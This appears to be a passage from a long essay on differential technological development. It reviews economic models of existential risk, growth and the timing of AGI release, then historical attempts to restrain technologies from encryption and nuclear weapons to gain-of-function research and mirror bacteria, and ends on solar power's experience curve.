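The constants *α* and *β* set how strongly technology raises the risk and how strongly sacrifice lowers it. A poor society sacrifices nothing, so its risk rises with technology. As it gets richer, it sacrifices more and more, and if *γ* is above 1, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting. This pattern is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

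In their simulation, the annual risk is 0.1 percent today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or less than a tenth of a point per year of extra progress. By the same arithmetic, holding back all technology for a year would be worthwhile if people used the time to lower the total risk by a tenth of a point in some other way.

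The fall in risk in the later part of the curve depends on somebody choosing well for everyone. In 2019, a commenter on an early draft, under the post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a problem specific to AI. If people fix a powerful AI's values before they realise that growth is raising the risk, the AI may underestimate the danger and never spend resources on reducing it.

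Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which faster growth leads to catastrophe. Safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so the risk in year *t* is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. Total risk stays finite if technology grows a little more slowly than in proportion to time, but catastrophe becomes certain if it grows a little faster. Treaties and inspectorates that take decades to build might well follow such a timetable, in which case faster technology would outpace them.

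The case for speed therefore applies only when all technologies advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging ways to engineer pathogens may lower pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research would. In a later version of the paper (2025), they express their result as the growth rate that minimises risk, which is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Growth above that rate increases risk.

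### Whether progress brings the end closer

Moving faster reduces state risk, which builds up over time, but it does not necessarily reduce transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if every new experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, running the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. Toby Ord showed how much this matters for the value of progress in general.

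In Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the value of the future is the area under a curve of how well things are going at each moment. If *v*(*t*) is the height of the curve and humanity ends at time *T*, the value is

$$V=\int_0^T v(t)\,dt$$

In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) finds that the value of moving all progress forward by a year depends on whether humanity's end also comes a year sooner. If the end date stays the same, humanity skips a year at today's level, *v*(0), and gains one at the final level, *v*(*T*). The total value then changes by about *v*(*T*) − *v*(0), which is a large gain if life at the end is much better than life now. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity just loses the year at today's level, so the total value falls by about *v*(0).

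Faster technological progress would not change when an asteroid arrives, but it could bring forward a catastrophe that follows from a particular invention. Ord thinks the usual argument for progress fails because people know too little about which case is more likely. He recommends finding out more, or trying to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, which is the aim of DTD.

Economists can avoid this result by assuming that value itself counts for less the later it comes. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* quotes Ord's reply that this bases the case for progress on impatience, with people getting good things sooner even if they get fewer of them. Crawford's earlier point that growth compounds doesn't change the result, because the loss is still a year of *v*(0) however steeply Ord's curve rises.

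### Estimates for engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, tried to put real estimates on the trade-off. Clancy considered a philanthropist who makes science more efficient. Cures and higher incomes arrive sooner, but so does the ability to engineer deadlier viruses, which begins what Clancy calls a time of perils.

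In Clancy's preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If the new dangers could never end civilisation, they would have to kill roughly 0.15 percent of the population each year to outweigh the benefits. With eight billion people, that is 12 million deaths a year, well above what forecasters expect.

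The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. A simplified version of the comparison is that faster science is worthwhile if

$$B>\varepsilon V$$

where *B* is the benefit after subtracting the cost of lesser disasters, *ε* is the extinction risk that faster science adds, and *V* is the value of humanity's future. If *V* is measured in years of present welfare, the same *B* can justify a large risk to a short future or a tiny risk to a long one.

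Clancy took his estimates of risk from a tournament in which 170 people debated and revised their forecasts. Half were superforecasters, who had predicted short-term events well, and half were experts on the risks. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 4 percent chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median was about 10 percent. The two groups disagreed far more about extinction. Clancy calculated that the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'.

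In one version of the model, anyone who trusts the experts' estimate of extinction risk should oppose faster science if they value the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. If that threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, the superforecasters' lower estimate raises it to about 14,000 years. Someone who shares Cowen's guess that civilisation has 600 or 700 years left could therefore oppose faster science on the experts' forecast but support it on the superforecasters'. A longtermist who hopes for millions of years would oppose it on either forecast, unless it also brought safety sooner. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and allows that science could eventually make the time of perils safer, which would be a reason to get through it faster.

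Clancy's model concerns science in general, but he also discusses whether people can separate good technology from bad. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He added that attempts to keep military science apart from the rest had worked for perhaps five years at a time. Clancy replies that several years of separation could now be quite valuable, if advanced AI might soon provide defences against engineered viruses.

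### Learning before release

For a single technology, much of the value of waiting comes from learning whether it is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that many sectors could adopt. People learn over time whether it is harmful, and a sector that has already adopted it may be unable to switch back if it is.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in the *Online Appendix* to the published article, derive the greatest potential damage at which a sector should still adopt. When the new technology is far more productive than the old one, their formula reduces to approximately

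$$D=1+\frac{\rho-g}{\mu\lambda\eta}$$

Here *D* is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output with the technology, *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future, and *g* is the technology's growth rate. The three terms in the denominator are *μ*, the probability that the technology is harmful; *λ*, the annual chance that a harmful technology causes a disaster; and *η*, the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

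If a technology is as likely to be harmful as not, and *λ* is 10 percent, *η* is 50 percent and *ρ* − *g* is 2 percent, only sectors whose potential damage is below 1.8 times their output should adopt it at first. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that it is harmful drops to 27 percent and the threshold rises to 2.5. After twenty years without one, the probability is 12 percent and the threshold is 4.4. The best policy is to start with low-risk sectors and speed up adoption as people become more confident that the technology is safe.

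The formula also shows that a faster-growing technology can warrant a slower release. If growth rises by one percentage point in the example, *ρ* − *g* falls to 1 percent and the starting threshold drops from 1.8 to 1.4. The damage grows with the technology's power, so a sector that cannot switch back has more to lose. Private firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage. In the model, a rule covering all sectors equally helps but usually isn't enough, since a chatbot in a shop and the same system in a power station need different rules.

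This is a good argument for gradual adoption when the first accidents would be survivable, but it applies poorly to existential risk. Twenty years without visible harm are reassuring only if a harmful technology would probably have caused some by then, and after the first accident with a self-spreading pathogen, it could be too late to learn from it.

Society can also learn about a technology by using it more, which is faster but riskier than waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, June 2026) models both ways of learning. In the model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it also gains more from success or suffers less from harm than the public does. The regulator can tax the scale-up, cap it, or do both. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result across everything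 the firm might know and every way its interests might differ from the public's.

The answer is a speed limit that changes as evidence comes in. If *ℓ* is the level of the technology and *ℓ̄* is the level allowed at time *t*, the penalty is

$$\phi_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\ell_t\le\bar\ell_t\\ \infty & \text{if }\ell_t>\bar\ell_t\end{cases}$$

The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose itself, given the information it has. A firm that wants to go faster may be ignoring harm to others, so the limit stops it. A firm that chooses to go slower has probably learned something worrying, and the public benefits from its caution. A tax could discourage the firm even when it has good news. The paper also proves that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule that is both robust in the paper's sense and one the regulator would never later want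 to abandon.

In an extension of the model, waiting gives researchers time to fix the technology as well as study it. A dangerous technology becomes safe at some annual rate, which may be lower once it is widely used. If the rate is 20 percent while use is limited, the technology has a 37 percent chance of still being dangerous after five years, compared with 78 percent if the rate falls to 5 percent under wide use. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. But the model has one firm and no foreign rivals, and a regulator would have to estimate how quickly the technology can be made safe in order to set the limit.

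### How long to wait

Damon Binder set out a simple way to calculate a delay in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, stands for AI that can do most of what people can, but the model fits any technology that carries a transition risk and would end a state risk if it worked. Let *p<sub>t</sub>* be the transition risk if people release the technology in year *t*, and *s* the state risk in each year before that. The chance of coming through both is

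$$(1-s)^t(1-p_t)$$

Waiting another year improves this chance if

$$p_t-p_{t+1}>s(1-p_{t+1})$$

The left side is how much safer the release becomes. The right side is slightly less than *s*, the chance that something else goes wrong in the meantime.

As an illustration, let the transition risk start at 10 percent and fall by a tenth of itself every year, and let the state risk be 0.2 percent a year. The first year of waiting cuts the transition risk from 10 to 9 percent, a gain of one percentage point for a cost of about 0.2. By year 15 the transition risk is down to 2.06 percent. Another year would remove 0.21 points and cost almost 0.20, so it is barely worth having. Leaving out the small correction on the right side, the two balance when

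$$0.1\times0.1\times0.9^t=s\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{\ln(100s)}{\ln 0.9}$$

which gives 15.3 years. If the state risk is 0.4 percent, the formula gives 8.7, and with the correction about 9. Waiting 15 years in the first case raises the chance of survival from 90 to 95 percent. Waiting nine years in the second raises it to about 93 percent.

The speed of safety work matters at least as much as the state risk. The table shows the year when waiting stops being worthwhile, with the transition risk still starting at 10 percent.

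| Yearly fall in transition risk | State risk of 0.2 percent a year | State risk of 0.4 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of itself | No wait | No wait |
| 5 percent of itself | About year 19 | About year 6 |
| 10 percent of itself | About year 15 | About year 9 |
| 30 percent of itself | About year 8 | About year 6 |

Long delays are best when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If the work achieves very little, delaying release adds almost no safety. If it goes very quickly, most of the achievable safety comes early, so further delay adds little. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds the same pattern in a model that also counts the benefits of release.

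The calculation above leaves out those benefits. They are easy to add if people can say how much risk they would accept to get the benefits a year sooner. A society that would accept an extra 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe should add that to the state risk of 0.2 percent and stop waiting at about year 9 instead of year 15.

Bostrom puts the benefits far higher. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure ageing if it goes well. In his simplest comparison, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and success would give them 1,400. Launching it at a risk *x* therefore lengthens the average life if

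$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. An average of 40 years left implies a death rate of about 2.5 percent a year. Anyone who counted that as state risk in the worked example would not wait at all, because the first year removes only one percentage point of transition risk. But Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people here. Those who give great weight to future generations would care much more about extinction than about ordinary deaths, and would wait longer.

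The model also omits rivals. If a careless competitor has a 5 percent chance each year of releasing its own version first, at a transition risk that stays at 10 percent, waiting is worthwhile only until about year 7. Binder points out that a rival may also have a higher state risk. A government that saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would release the technology at a transition risk of about 9 percent, while humanity as a whole, with a state risk of 0.1 percent, should wait until the transition risk falls to about 1 percent. Publishing a safety technique could even increase the danger if it made the technology safe enough for that government to release but still too risky for humanity as a whole.

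*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) makes a similar comparison for AI. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put the state risk from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters at 0.003 percent a year, about 300 times smaller than the reduction in AI risk from waiting a year. On these estimates, superintelligence could be delayed for centuries if humanity faced no other risks.

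McAleese thinks the threat from other new technologies is the best argument for hurrying, since a safe superintelligence could help people survive them. Ord's figures imply a risk of about 8 percent this century from engineered pandemics and other dangers that people may create. Spread evenly, that is about 0.08 percent a year, or a twelfth of the guessed gain from waiting. McAleese adds that DTD could slow those technologies too, which would make a delay to AI safer. This is a reason to slow risky technologies as a group, because holding back only one leaves people exposed to the others while they wait.

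### The speed of safety research

The effort needed to make AI safe also changes over time, so the best time to pause may be later. Researchers who start early can protect people from the first dangerous systems, but they may study designs that nobody ends up using. Later researchers have better tools and can study the actual systems. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan was to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Pausing then could be more productive, but it relies on developers recognising the right moment and on nobody stealing or copying the system during the pause.

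*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how much a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The two promises are a ceiling on the monthly risk of losing control of AI and, to keep a rival from overtaking, a 12-month limit on how far development may fall behind its full-speed schedule. In the paper's scenario, the final AI system's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so the deadline is 30 months.

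The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. If it is half as productive, the regulator must break one of them. An error that large is possible because Gan fitted the scenario to judgements by the AI Futures Project, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a similar method. Its productivity figure implies that a company devoting its usual share of computing power to safety would halve the danger about every eight months, but this figure also comes from a judgement about risk rather than from observed reductions in danger.

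McAleese's one percentage point a year is a guess, Binder's 10 percent a year is an illustration, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assign no value to the rate at which a dangerous technology becomes safe. The best version of DTD could be a short pause, a delay of decades or no restraint at all, depending largely on this rate. Economists have measured how far money and rules shift research from one subject to another, but nobody has measured how much a year of the redirected work lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

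## Past attempts to hold a technology back

Calculating how long to delay a technology is useful only if someone can enforce the delay. The evidence on whether this is possible comes mostly from history. Sandberg reviewed more than a dozen attempts to restrain a technology, from Canada's ban on margarine to the treaties against chemical weapons. The margarine ban lasted from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. None of the bans was completely effective, but some made a large difference.

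According to Sandberg, bans can work when:

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, or its use is obvious
- few people want it, or nobody does
- a single body decides and enforces

Attempts to hold a technology back tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to watch, when they have strong incentives to get it, and when many regulators, developers or customers have a say.

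Sandberg also found that bans restrain research and business more than they restrain the technology itself. Decades of prohibition have drastically reduced scientific research on recreational drugs without ending their production or use. Criminals found new ways to make fentanyl and designed compounds that the law did not cover. Scientists work in the open and depend on grants and reputation, so they usually obey bans. Their compliance helps DTD when the danger comes from a university laboratory, but a ban that criminals ignore can also stop the researchers who would have found a countermeasure.

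Sandberg warns against citing two famous examples of successful restraint. Chinese dynasties banned overseas trade at various times between 1371 and 1727, but they were mainly trying to suppress piracy and rebellion, and the rules changed repeatedly. There is also little evidence that the Ottoman Empire comprehensively banned printing until 1727, as writers often claim. Europeans may have exaggerated the ban to explain why they thought the empire backward.

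### Encryption and nuclear weapons

In the 1990s the American government used export controls to slow the spread of advanced encryption because it worried about criminals and national security. Encryption met none of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban. Anyone could copy an algorithm, companies wanted secure products, and trade over the internet was growing in many countries. The controls largely failed, and the government relaxed most of them in 2000.

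People who favour defensive technologies have little reason to regret this. Buterin counts cryptography as one, so stricter controls would probably have held back defence. The officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but banks, hospitals and ordinary customers needed it too.

Nuclear weapons were easier to control because a country needs scarce materials and specialised plants to make them. Governments could not keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict access to uranium, key components and processing methods. Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than law to keep these controls in place.

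Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, estimates in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. If each of those arsenals came from one of the programmes counted, between 71 and 76 percent of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. That share is impressive for a weapon that offers such an obvious advantage, though the count includes programmes that governments only considered and might have dropped anyway.

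Non-proliferation also began after the bomb existed. It slowed the weapon's spread to new countries, but the countries that already had bombs went on to build many thousands more. Its record is good evidence that governments can limit how many countries have a dangerous technology, but much weaker evidence that they can prevent one from being built at all, which is what Bostrom wanted for self-copying nanobots.

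### Blinding lasers and human cloning

In October 1995 countries agreed on a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people. It has been in force since July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had thought production of the weapons was imminent, called the agreement historic. The last time governments had banned a weapon of military interest before it was used on the battlefield was in 1868, when they banned exploding bullets.

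The protocol has had broad support, and armies have shown little interest in the banned weapons. Some have developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind sensors, which Sandberg thinks may partly circumvent the protocol. An army that can dazzle enemy soldiers and disable their equipment loses little by giving up lasers that blind permanently. The protocol shows that countries can agree on a ban early when they give up little by doing so.

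After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep, most countries condemned or banned human cloning. Sandberg says this restriction appears to have succeeded simply because very few people want to clone themselves or anyone else.

Condemnation alone did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from altering the genes of human embryos that became children. His case differs from human cloning in several ways, but one is that he expected a medical benefit and scientific fame, whereas it is hard to think of a common problem that only cloning a person would solve. Human cloning is therefore weak evidence that a ban on a profitable technology would work.

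### Making pathogens more transmissible

Experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly are a type of gain-of-function research, and virologists use them to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for new work of this kind on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause applied only to federal money. The government ended it in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case.

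Nobody can tell from the following years whether the pause made the world safer. Suppose the experiments had a one in 1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic. A three-year pause would have had about a 0.3 percent chance of preventing one. This would be a large benefit if the pandemic killed millions, but even without the pause, the experiments would almost certainly not have started a pandemic in those three years.

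The rules have since become much stricter. In 2025 President Trump ordered funding agencies to suspend work that might be dangerous, and in July 2026 the White House approved a permanent policy. The new policy replaced one from 2024 on reviewing risky research, according to ASPR (2026), the health department's office for emergency preparedness. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of medical research, and in its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director called the new policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

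Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund an experiment that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven results:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
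- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

An independent board reviews work that might meet this definition. Researchers must judge whether their own proposals meet it, and each year the board may audit up to a quarter of those they say do not. Anyone who fails to recognise and report dangerous results may lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

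These penalties would worry almost any university, and the rules are also vague. The White House declares that such research should not happen "in any circumstance", but in a footnote it tells officials to weigh the research's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against the harm. A scientist who studies drug resistance by making a tuberculosis strain resistant to a drug produces one of the seven results. Whether the experiment is forbidden depends on how serious the reviewer thinks the possible harm to society is.

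Scientists have criticised the policy for several reasons. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reported that forty projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, and that about half of them were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules for risky pathogen research, said officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology would rather invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research*.

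The American government can easily enforce the ban among the scientists it funds, since it controls their grants, but it has less control over anyone else. Institutions that take federal money must report dangerous work paid for from other sources, but extending the prohibition to private funding would need further legislation. The policy still allows scientists to design new biological agents on a computer, unless they work with a foreign organisation or person of concern. Agencies have until January 2027 to publish detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until they have published it and set up the review system.

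The ban restricts the work fairly severely, but it doesn't stop a foreign government from paying for the same experiment. If the tuberculosis projects were mostly safe, the United States has given up useful medical research for a smaller reduction in risk than one would expect from the number of suspended projects.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life on Earth generally uses only one form of each, with proteins of one handedness and DNA of the other. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Scientists fear that it could grow inside people, animals and plants, and that it could spread because it would have no natural predators, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

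In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning against creating mirror bacteria (CNRS Le journal, *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). They said that nobody should create them, even as an experiment in a very secure laboratory, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts (*Biological risk from the mirror world*). This is close to relinquishment, but only for a narrow line of work. Scientists can still study individual mirror molecules, which might lead to better medicines, although they disagree about how close to a living cell such research should come.

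Some of the 38 had been trying to create mirror life. Like most scientists who considered the matter, they had thought it would interact too little with ordinary life to do harm, but they changed their minds after discussing it in depth. Their decision is good evidence of restraint, since they had wanted to do the work and gave it up because of the danger. It is much less clear whether a company with large profits at stake would be as easy to persuade.

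Forgoing mirror bacteria requires little immediate sacrifice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that they appear to offer few substantial benefits and are probably at least ten years away. It contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which were already in use when experts raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Campaigners against mirror bacteria have also avoided a common problem that Sandberg describes, in which people notice a technology only after others have come to depend on it.

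An immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (2025) did not fully accept the warning and wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond to mirror bacteria and of the many drugs that might work against them. If existing drugs worked well, the danger to people would be smaller, but no one could treat every wild animal and plant.

By the end of 2026 the call had gained wide support but little legal force. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to make mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. In the same month, GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reported that an American and a Chinese arms control organisation had jointly stated that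 mirror organisms should never exist, and that the British government had committed to work on the risk. Huxiu found in September that no government had yet passed a law against the research, and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it now.

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes mirror life as still strictly hypothetical. That is encouraging, but the restraint has not yet been tested, since nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in two years anyway. It will face a harder test if work on mirror molecules makes the last steps easy.

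### How the cases fit Sandberg's conditions

| Technology | Large, visible equipment? | Low demand? | Single point of decision? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | No | No | No | Controls largely failed |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | Slower spread; nine countries have them |
| Blinding lasers | Partly | Yes | No | Little interest, but armies have similar devices |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | The ban appears to hold |
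| More transmissible pathogens | No | No | For federal grants only | Funding stops; other work may continue |
| Mirror bacteria | Not yet clear | Yes | No | Nobody appears to be building them |

Encryption is the only technology in the table that meets none of the conditions, and the only one whose controls largely failed. This match is weaker evidence for the conditions than it looks, because Sandberg derived them from the first four cases and a few others. The pathogen rules and the campaign against mirror bacteria are better tests, but both are recent.

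If these conditions are correct, they count against the strongest versions of DTD. Sandberg expects that someone will eventually develop a deadly technology that needs no large equipment, even if it is banned. An engineered virus fits that description better than a nuclear weapon does. Demand could still be low, since hardly anyone wants a pandemic, but if enough people were able to cause one, even a very small number willing to do so would be too many.

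### What two collections of cases found

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. Its staff found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier writing, then picked promising ones, according to the group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. They have investigated three in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more candidates that they have not investigated, such as airships and fracking.

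The benefits given up were very large. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reported that cooling the Earth artificially might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and activists prevented most of the research. Safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Infecting volunteers to test COVID vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but researchers ran the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

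Korzekwa concluded that social norms can constrain even valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Individual scientists can have great influence early on. Preventing people from using a technology can also slow its development, because builders get less practice. French and American nuclear plants became cheaper with experience until about 1970, after which their costs rose.

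But Korzekwa doubted that anyone's temptation was as large as the totals. A vaccine company that finished a month early would not have collected the value of the lives it saved. The temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, which is still a lot of money but makes the refusal less surprising.

The three examples also show how badly societies can misjudge which technologies to restrain. Nuclear power can replace coal, and faster vaccine trials would help people defend themselves against a pandemic, so society may have held back a substitute and a protective technology. People disagree about geoengineering. If societies can resist valuable technologies but often resist the wrong ones, DTD will not work without better judgement about what to restrict, even if enforcement improves.

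In a comment on another writer's history of an abandoned technology, Maas described a list of about 160 possible cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, many of which needed much more investigation. The list includes Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radioactive dust as a weapon, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet.

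Governments gave up some projects because of risk, treaties or public pressure, and others because of cost or quarrels between departments. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also attributes the early decline of the electric car partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries seem at least as likely an explanation.

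Maas thinks people underestimate how often technologies are held back. People remember the weapons that armies built better than the ones armies abandoned, and may assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even though its developers thought it could. Maas found that restraint was easier when a project would take a long time to produce benefits, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. Maas thinks these features are weaker or absent in AI.

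### The dispute over partial bans

None of these cases shows that a ban can hold perfectly, which is Bostrom's standard for technologies that could end humanity after a single breach. Nielsen argued that an imperfect ban is still worth having, like a house lock, but he and Bostrom are partly discussing different dangers.

The harm from some technologies grows with the amount in use. Korzekwa notes that people who worry about nuclear waste probably consider two power plants about twice as bad as one. On that view, a ban that prevents 80 percent of the plants would prevent about 80 percent of the harm. Chemicals that damage the ozone layer work in the same way, and Bostrom accepted imperfect enforcement for them.

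When one breach is enough to cause disaster, an imperfect ban only buys time. Suppose a ban lowers the yearly chance of a breach from 2 percent to half a percent, as in the earlier example of a device that could end humanity. Over 20 years, the chance of a breach falls from 33 percent to 10 percent. Over 500 years, it falls only from nearly 100 percent to 92 percent. The ban is therefore very valuable if a defence will be ready in 20 years, but has little lasting use if no defence ever comes.

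A partial ban can delay a technology for longer when one company controls something that everyone needs. Nielsen's example is ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the advanced machines that print circuits on computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen wrote in January 2024 that replacing what ASML does might take well over a decade, but that people in the industry gave different explanations for its lead. Governments may therefore find it hard to create such a bottleneck where none exists.

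A ban can also do harm if people evade it. Work may move to secret laboratories or less careful countries, where inspectors can't see it and safety may be worse. A partial ban could therefore be worse than no ban. This is much less of a concern for mirror bacteria, which few people want to make, than for a technology that many governments are competing to build.

### What the record leaves unknown

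Maas's list and AI Impacts' collection can't be used to calculate how often bans succeed, because both come from searches for restraint and so mostly contain cases in which people held back. A government could be optimistic about the next ban if there were 160 genuine successes among 200 attempts, but not if there were 160 among 5,000. Sandberg included failures, but chose the cases by hand. The nuclear count is more useful because it tries to include every country that considered a bomb, but it covers only one technology.

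Low demand for a technology can also look like successful restraint. Maas attributes the end of American weather control programmes after the Vietnam War to treaties. Sandberg, like Cremer and Kemp, counts the treaty against hostile weather modification among the more successful restrictions, but notes that the technology was limited and unreliable, and that useful weather weapons still do not exist. Armies may therefore have given up very little under the treaty.

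A simple calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a ban works perfectly or has no effect. Let *u* be the chance that nobody would have developed the technology even without a ban. If the technology then fails to appear, the probability that the ban works is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5u}=\frac{1}{1+u}$$

For something like human cloning, *u* might be 90 percent, and the observer's confidence in the ban would rise only from 50 to 53 percent. For a technology that people badly want, with a *u* of 10 percent, the observer's confidence would rise to 91 percent. One success against strong demand therefore provides as much evidence as many successes against weak demand. Of the cases in the table, nuclear non-proliferation comes closest to a success against strong demand, although it slowed the spread of the weapons without stopping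 it.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular ban. *Are technologies inevitable* gives reasons to think a ban could matter a lot and reasons to think it could matter little. Small-scale attempts to replay the history of technology suggest that early accidents have lasting effects. But people can probably discover the same regularities in nature by many routes, which supports the technology completion conjecture.

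A surge in research after a restriction ends can be evidence that the restriction was working. Research on cooling the Earth had long been taboo when the influential climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold, according to Korzekwa. Rising concern about the climate may explain part of the increase, but its suddenness suggests that the taboo had been stopping scientists who wanted to do the work.

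## How far money and rules have redirected research

Histories of bans mostly record whether a technology appeared. Economists have measured how much research shifts when governments change a price, a grant or a rule, usually by comparing the affected field with a similar one that the policy didn't affect. Solar power, the example that supporters of differential technological development cite most often, has no such comparison field, but its price records go back half a century.

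### Solar power and the experience curve

Sandbrink and colleagues treat low-emission technology as a model for managing the timing of riskier fields such as synthetic biology. The best evidence for the model is the experience curve of solar modules, the fall of about 20 percent in price with every doubling of total shipments. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is the price when manufacturers have shipped a total of *Q*<sub>0</sub>, the price at a later total *Q* is about

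$$P=P_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-0.32}$$

Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in shipments, leave about 11 percent of the original price.

Solar modules get cheaper as workers get better at their jobs and manufacturers standardise their products, redesign them and adopt improvements from similar ones. Lower prices increase sales, which brings the next doubling of total production sooner. For a long time few customers would pay full price, so governments covered part of it. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and a German law of 2000 guaranteed panel owners a high price for their electricity for twenty years.

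By 2025 manufacturers were selling solar modules for about ten US cents per watt, roughly a thousandth of the mid-1970s price after inflation. The world had installed well over two trillion watts of capacity, and solar power had supplied about 7 percent of its electricity in 2024. If prices fell 20 percent with each doubling of capacity, as the rule predicts, a thousandfold drop would take 31 doublings. There had been fewer than 25. Prices fell faster than predicted partly because Chinese manufacturers built more factory capacity than they could use and sold some modules at a loss.

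Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but sixty years later solar power still supplied only about 1 percent of the world's electricity.

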